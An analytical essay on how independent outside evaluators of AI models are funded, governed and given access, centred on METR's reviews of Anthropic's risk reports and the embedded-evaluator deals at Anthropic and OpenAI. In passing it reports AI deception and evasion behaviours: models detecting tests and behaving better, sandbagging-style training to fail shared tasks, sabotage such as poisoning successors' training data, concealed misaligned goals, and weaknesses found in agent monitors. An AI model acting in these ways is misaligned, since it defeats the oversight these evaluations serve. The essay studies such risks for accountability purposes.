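Payment can influence an evaluator even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Suppose a contractor charges an AI company $100,000 for a yearly test, whatever the result, and expects a 90% chance of renewal after a pass and a 50% chance after a failure. A failing verdict then costs the contractor an expected $40,000 in next year's fees. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this conflict, in which evaluators that need steady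 demand from AI companies have a reason to keep those companies happy. Signing a two-year contract at the start would remove the $40,000 incentive from the first year's test.

Evaluators that charge nothing can also depend on developers. If an organisation's reputation rests on testing models before release, it loses something valuable when a developer stops inviting it to test them.

### What the Forum asks for and what SecureBio promises

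The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, addressed its minimum conditions of 18 September 2026 to the companies that build the most capable models. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published principles for its own assessments. SecureBio belongs to the Forum and helped to write AEF-1, the Forum's earlier and more detailed standard, so it would be surprising if the two documents clashed. They do differ in what they cover:

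| Point | Forum's letter | SecureBio's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator | No developer may exercise organisational or financial control over its work |
| Payment | Never contingent on findings, and secure even after unflattering ones | Never contingent on results. Some companies cover the costs and others pay nothing, and reports disclose which |
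| Other business | No other significant commercial business with AI companies | Reports disclose other conflicts, under a separate policy |
| Choice of tests | Evaluators keep full editorial control and may choose any reasonable method | SecureBio chooses the methods and keeps some tasks secret from everyone outside |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive customer data | SecureBio asks for near-final models and for versions without safety training or filters, and reports when access was too limited |
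| Publication | Companies may redact only to protect listed interests, within a time limit | SecureBio publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate. Developers can point out confidential business information but cannot hide bad results |
| Disagreement | Several evaluators per company, free to say where they differ | No equivalent |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | No equivalent |
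| Mistakes | No equivalent | SecureBio publishes corrections |

Many of the differences arise because the letter makes demands of companies, while the principles bind an evaluator, SecureBio, which cannot grant itself access or protect itself from a lawsuit. The principles are more specific than the letter about protecting the tests, which SecureBio can promise to do. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't work out which tasks to train on, and it regularly compares results on its secret tasks with results on the rest. In tests of dangerous abilities, it would be suspicious if a model did worse on the shared tasks than on the secret ones, because a developer could make its model look safer by training it to fail or refuse the shared tasks.

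Both documents allow ordinary fees from developers, and neither sets a minimum length for the arrangement. The letter's protection against retaliation would help an evaluator if a company sued it, but a company that declines to renew can usually give a reason other than retaliation.

### Gaps in the checklist

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, AEF-1 dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard used to judge them. Professions often work this way, but it makes criticism from outside the group more useful.

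In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examines a question on the AEF-1 checklist about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there now, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

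Bak-Coleman found ties between evaluators and developers that a question about simultaneous employment does not cover. One evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered no to that question. A former OpenAI consultant later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither case shows that a finding was wrong. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own list of disclosures, so a reader of the full report could learn about them, but someone who read only the checklist answer could not.

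AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor that would benefit from a bad result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have stricter rules for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

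AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover all of these cases. But the evaluator still has to decide what is relevant, and a checklist is most useful when it removes that decision. The filter company could ask more directly whether, in the past four years, anyone working on the test has received money from the company or a competitor, or discussed a job with either.

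### Who should write which tests

Independence can't be the only criterion for choosing an evaluator, because the most independent candidate may be unable to do the work. Thurnherr and colleagues propose first identifying who is capable of developing a test, then choosing the most suitable of those candidates. They distinguish four arrangements: a government institute writes the test itself, the institute writes it with contractors, a third party paid by the institute or a company writes it independently, or the AI company writes its own.

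The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text lists eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how strongly the developer of the test wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works. Among capable candidates, the memo favours whoever can produce an effective test fastest and is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. A candidate with a conflict of interest is more acceptable when a public body could detect a bad test.

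Two of the memo's examples concern biological weapons but lead to different choices of evaluator. Testers may need classified information and deep access to a model to find out whether it can give detailed instructions for advanced weapons, so the memo assigns this work to government institutes. To find out whether a model helps people by explaining publicly available information, researchers can compare how well people do with and without the model. This requires experts in biology but little access to the model and no classified information, so the memo recommends funding several third parties and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify.

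The criteria have no weights, and Thurnherr and colleagues say the framework is not detailed enough to settle every case. Some of the memo's contributors also worked at Apollo Research and SecureBio, whose sector would receive the funding the memo recommends. The memo lists these affiliations, and its argument does not depend on them.

By these criteria, an outsider is the better choice to test the filter. Writing plainly worded requests for weapons instructions takes some knowledge of weapons, but no classified information and no access to the filter's code. The test requires few resources, and anyone with access to the requests can judge whether they are realistic. The team that created the filter knows most about its known weaknesses, so that team could write an additional set of requests that exploit them, and the outsider could report the results for the two sets separately.

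### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected the comparison within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss.

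METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and estimates that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars.

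Gyges also traces an indirect funding route from Anthropic investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which in turn gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

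Gyges objects that METR is much smaller than Anthropic, citing METR's figure of about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, against Anthropic's thousands. The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

METR's defenders can answer much of this criticism by pointing to its record. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Updates* page also lists exercises at both Anthropic and OpenAI in which its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents. An evaluator merely protecting its friends would have had little reason to publish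 these findings.

METR can also reply that it had not claimed the role Gyges attacks. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because the field had no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, replacing METR with an accounting firm would improve independence, but the firm would still have no reliable test to run.

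METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could now pay for much of the computing it gets free. It would still need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model.

The reply has limits because METR disagreed with Anthropic about an early-warning threshold but accepted the more important conclusion that the risk was low. A mildly biased evaluator might do the same. Readers also can't see criticisms that an evaluator softened before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of the same report, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

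Much of the dispute is about what "check" means. Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, so the comparison with bank supervisors fails on that point. But METR can still tell the public things that only Anthropic would otherwise have known. METR's social ties matter most when a finding depends on judgement, such as whether a risk is "low", and less when METR reports a weakness that others can reproduce.

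In its conflict policy, METR sensibly asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment "materially less" after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and applies it to the whole sector. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that judged oil companies.

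Many of the charities belong to or grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long worried about AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the movement. Shared beliefs can bias an evaluator too, but not necessarily in a developer's favour. Someone who joined the movement out of fear of AI might overstate a danger, while someone who trusts a particular company's leaders might understate it.

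The ties also vary widely between organisations. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic gave it 32% of its 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI gave 6%. METR would have had to refuse these donations. They came with no restrictions, and Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But that rule applies to individual staff, and more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who probably own shares in two of the companies it evaluates. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the percentages so that readers can judge its independence themselves.

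### Who should pay

Some evaluators also sell developers other services, and that income can influence the evaluators more than the evaluation fee does. Suppose the contractor that would lose an expected $40,000 in testing fees also sells the filter company $1 million of security work a year. If a failing verdict makes the company ten percentage points less likely to keep buying that work, the contractor loses another $100,000 on average. For much the same reason, American law has barred accounting firms since 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the publicly traded companies they audit.

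Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could easily afford to lose the fee, so its other dealings with Anthropic matter more. In December 2025, the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. The Forum's letter does not define how much business with an AI company counts as "significant". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size can meet that condition and still have a lot of business with Anthropic to lose.

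Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that disliked a report could not punish the evaluator by cancelling its next contract. But the industry would still supply the money, and if developers also appointed the fund's board, they could collectively steer work towards lenient evaluators. The evaluators' independence therefore depends as much on who sits on the board as on the pooling.

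Public funding would free evaluators from depending on the industry's money, though governments have interests of their own, as the commerce secretary's remarks on CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation showed. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could also negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf. This would help small organisations in particular, because a company finds it harder to refuse a government than a nonprofit with 35 staff.

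Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organisations, which would give evaluators a more formal position. In the usual proposal, a government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies to check whether AI systems meet them. Licensing would resolve one of Gyges's objections, because a verifier's standing would no longer depend on one company's goodwill. But if developers can choose between licensed verifiers and pay them directly, the verifiers may compete by being easy to satisfy. Critics made the same complaint about credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were paid by the banks whose products they rated. To prevent this, the government could assign verifiers to developers, or retest a sample of approved systems and withdraw licences from verifiers that passed too many bad ones.

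### What the rules require

Some rules oblige a developer to use outside evaluators, while others only oblige it to say whether it did. In December 2026 the main ones compare as follows:

| Rule | Must the developer use outsiders? | Must it disclose whether it did? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, if it has signed the safety chapter and no exception applies | Yes, to the EU's AI Office |
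| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, once it takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signatories have pledged to | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary |

The EU Code, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed duty to use external evaluators. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to the companies' own testing. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information.

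A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar one that has already gone through the Code's full assessment, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory whose search fails must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office. This exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but it could become a loophole if companies offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

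Signing the Code is voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of these models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but lets the developers do this work themselves.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model of this size, they must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully report no involvement. However, the law penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so a promise of outside testing in a framework is enforceable.

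New York's RAISE Act, after amendments in 2026, largely follows the Californian approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

On paper, the White House Accord of September 2026 goes further than either state law. According to Anthropic, which signed it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's one-sentence summary doesn't specify what counts as independent, how often the evaluators must work, or what happens if a company breaks the pledge.

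The filter company would probably fall outside all four, because it built a chatbot filter rather than one of the world's largest models. Its customers would have to ask for outside testing themselves, and could write the terms into their contracts.

### Scoring three evaluators for the filter

Suppose the company has three candidates to test the new version. The first is its internal security team, which reports to a different executive from the filter team. The second is a contractor that would charge a fixed fee and already sells the company $1 million of security services a year. The third is a donor-funded nonprofit that would do the work for free. One of its staff used to work for the company and would take no part in the test, but the company could withdraw the nonprofit's access at any time.

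On each question, a candidate gets 0 if the company has control or a serious tie exists, 1 if control is shared or the tie is limited, and 2 if the evaluator is free of the company:

| Question | Internal team | Paid contractor | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, payment and selection | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Choice of tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access, time and publication | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other business and personal ties | 0 | 0 | 1 |
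| Power to end the arrangement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The nonprofit gets the maximum score for payment and selection because it offered to run the test unpaid and without being invited by the company. The contractor is separately owned, but the company picked it and pays it. All three evaluators would write their own requests. They get the same score for access, time and publication, but for different reasons. The internal team can see everything but can't publish, while the contractor and the nonprofit can publish but see only what the company shows them. The contractor scores higher than the nonprofit on how the arrangement can end because its contract guarantees the full fee even if the company stops the test early.

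A one-point difference between the contractor and the nonprofit means little, since another scorer could easily give a 1 where this table has a 0. The zeros are more informative because they show what to fix. If the company signed an agreement guaranteeing the nonprofit access until it had finished and published, the nonprofit's total would rise to 8. The contractor could reach 7 by giving up its security work for the company, but would be unlikely to trade $1 million a year for a $100,000 test. Little can be done to raise the internal team's score, because its zeros all come from having the same employer as the people it is checking.

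The scores also don't measure competence. If nobody at the nonprofit knows much about weapons, its requests may be so crude that even a poor filter catches them, and the company would get a misleadingly good result from its most independent candidate. The company could ask each candidate for ten sample requests and have an outside weapons specialist judge them without knowing who wrote which. If the nonprofit's samples were good enough, it should run the confirming test under the stronger agreement. The internal team could attack the filter before that test, when its knowledge of the company's systems is most useful and the creator team can still fix what it finds.

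## Checking a developer's evidence from inside the company

Some of the best evidence about the filter can't leave the company. The chatbot's logs contain customers' private messages, and the filter's code and training data would help competitors. Suppose the company invites two people from the nonprofit to work in its offices, where they can read this material and question the staff. They would be embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would see far more than other outsiders do, but readers of their report would have to take much of it on trust.

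### Reviewing, repeating and running new tests

The two evaluators could review the filter team's reasoning by reading the plan, log and results and checking whether the conclusion follows from them. They could also repeat the sealed test with the same requests and scoring, or run their own test, for example on harmful requests taken from the chatbot's logs.

A review can show that the team drew the wrong conclusion, but the reviewers usually have to assume that the numbers are right. Repeating the test checks the numbers but keeps any flaws in the test. A new test can reveal problems the team never looked for, but it takes the most time. If the new score is lower, the evaluators also have to work out whether the filter is worse than the team thought or the new requests are harder. The Frontier Model Forum's account of third-party assessment covers all three.

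OpenAI has described having outsiders confirm its methods when they could not run the tests themselves. In October 2025, for example, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and of how OpenAI responded to them. Such a review is useful when the method is the most likely source of error, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in how OpenAI ran the experiments.

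A single evaluation can combine a review of the developer's evidence with new tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR then ran a few tests of its own, including one in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report. METR had ten business days of access for these tests.

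Later that month, METR (2026) had the same length of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. METR was evaluating whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or whether the model had any particular alignment properties, so nobody should cite the evaluation as evidence of either. Anthropic could edit METR's drafts of both summaries, though METR approved the final wording.

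### The 2025 pilot review

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly examines the company's reasoning. The first review covered a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

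According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR also interviewed staff and used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. In follow-up questions, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

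METR agreed that the risk was low but found faults in Anthropic's argument. For instance, Anthropic had cited how easily hidden instructions tricked Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence about reliability on complex tasks. Rerunning Anthropic's tests would not have exposed this mistake, because Anthropic had drawn a wrong inference from correct results.

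METR and Anthropic disagreed more significantly about the model's written reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 could have misaligned goals without stating them there, so the absence of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR considered this possibility unlikely in practice, and the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the overall conclusion.

The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than half of the original ones or persuaded METR to drop them. Readers would have underestimated how many problems the first version of the report had if METR had not mentioned the earlier draft.

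METR had independent evidence for the claim about complex tasks because it had measured how long a task these models could complete. It relied mostly on Anthropic's tests for the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

### The reviews of March and May 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), the non-public evidence included a version of the report with five additional passages. METR also drew on its own measurements of the model and on preliminary results from tests it had not released.

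METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might detect when Anthropic was testing it and behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there could be more.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it could not have justified the model's release because it only became available afterwards. It is also better evidence of how the model behaves for ordinary customers than of how it might behave inside Anthropic, where it has different tools and access.

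Anthropic revised the report during this review too, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. It recommended that people read the first review, which covers the report as METR received it. Publishing both reviews is better than publishing only a review of the final version. If the nonprofit found ten errors in the filter team's record and the team fixed them all, customers would still want to know that the team had missed them.

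The May 2026 review was the most critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* records that Anthropic shared more non-public material and that METR also reused some material from an earlier review.

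METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was a survey about how the model was used within Anthropic. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its broad, poorly framed questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of 20 people, for example, would move the result by five percentage points. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

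METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would not have agreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The second reason is weaker, since a company that had automated much of its research might not announce it. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is therefore accurate but misleading, because it gives the impression that Anthropic's report convinced METR.

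### The twofold speed-up

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in the 186-page document, but with noticeably less conviction. Its best tests on research tasks had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

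That made other evidence more important, including estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR could read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions with METR's own calculation:

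| Account | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | A central estimate just below two, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | One leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 |

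These accounts don't contradict each other. If Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, "not yet by a factor of 2" described it accurately. But someone who read only the public report could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought a figure above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

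Anthropic had some reason for the public wording, since it believed its estimate was more likely to be too high. It also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it could presumably have kept the private wording out. But the public report appeared in August and METR's review on 5 November, so readers went 12 weeks without knowing how close the private estimate was. An outsider could not have found the difference by testing Claude, only by reading both versions.

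In November, METR judged that the risk was low but that the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. These two judgments are consistent because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, Cotra judged that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

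METR examined this part of the August report much more closely than the part on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment part using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Saying only that METR reviewed the August report would hide this difference.

### How METR estimated the pace of progress

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its November review. It looked at how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15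 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores had risen in two periods:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

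If the index had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's results depended considerably on how it did the analysis:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
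| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers less uncertainty than the range of alternative analyses, because it takes the choice of method as given. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

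Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models the public has never used, along with the dates when most employees could first use them, so METR could place them on the same timeline as released models. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace.

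An outsider could not have obtained this evidence, but METR did not produce it independently. Brinsa notes that METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it expected. The assessment is therefore a new analysis of Anthropic's data. It can correct a bad inference but would probably miss a consistent error in the scores.

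METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The 80% figure helps to relate the November estimate to Anthropic's August statement, because the two make different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. Suppose the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI. Without AI, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level, so AI makes progress

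2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is a rough calculation, partly because the earlier pace already included some help from AI. It shows that METR's "twice as fast" doesn't by itself prove that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was wrong.

METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals, and METR was unsure how well it applies to other work. The benchmarks behind it are increasingly saturated. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning the kind of task or the range from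 1.3 to 3.

### What the redactions removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, so readers can't check METR's central conclusion. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which according to Bot Mutiny included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter because they could show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's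 were significantly uncertain. Another evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

The 2025 pilot had gone much better in this respect. Anthropic showed METR the report before and after redaction and asked it to comment publicly on how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, and that the reasons were justified on balance. Only a few of the removed details mattered to METR's assessment, namely how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about these points to the public report.

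The subject probably explains part of the change. Competitors gain little from evidence about how a model behaves in safety tests, but they could gain a lot from learning why a company's research is speeding up. If so, outsiders will find it hardest to check safety claims that depend on the pace of research, even when the developer cooperates.

Cotra had set a higher standard in September, arguing that outside scientists will usually have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible should not also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. The November assessment fell short of this standard, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A second team could read the same confidential material and publish its own estimate, which would show how much the conclusion depends on METR's judgement without giving competitors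 the evidence.

Besides redacting material, Anthropic limited the assessment by dropping one of its checks. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing between improving capabilities and work on safety. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

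Anthropic changed its arrangement with METR while the assessment was under way. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, with the aim of narrowing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The main terms differ:

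| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six METR staff | An agreed scope for each assessor, with access to suit it |
| Duration | Ongoing, as Amodei proposed it in September | A first phase, in which Apollo Research has four months |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
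| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic's terms are better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator with general access can follow a lead into another part of the company. But they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms give four organisations narrower but potentially deep access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needs.

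The first phase at OpenAI covers alignment and safeguards for models in training or in internal use. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. After an earlier exercise, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. An evaluator that finds a flaw needs further access to confirm that the company has fixed it.

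Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's public claims than an assessment written for outsiders.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept its word. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's November announcement referred instead to its commitments under the White House Accord, which it could meet by giving evaluators less access. If this first phase leads to broader access, the criticism will be much weaker.

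Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. Its team of six will write two reports, each listing the questions the team couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves.

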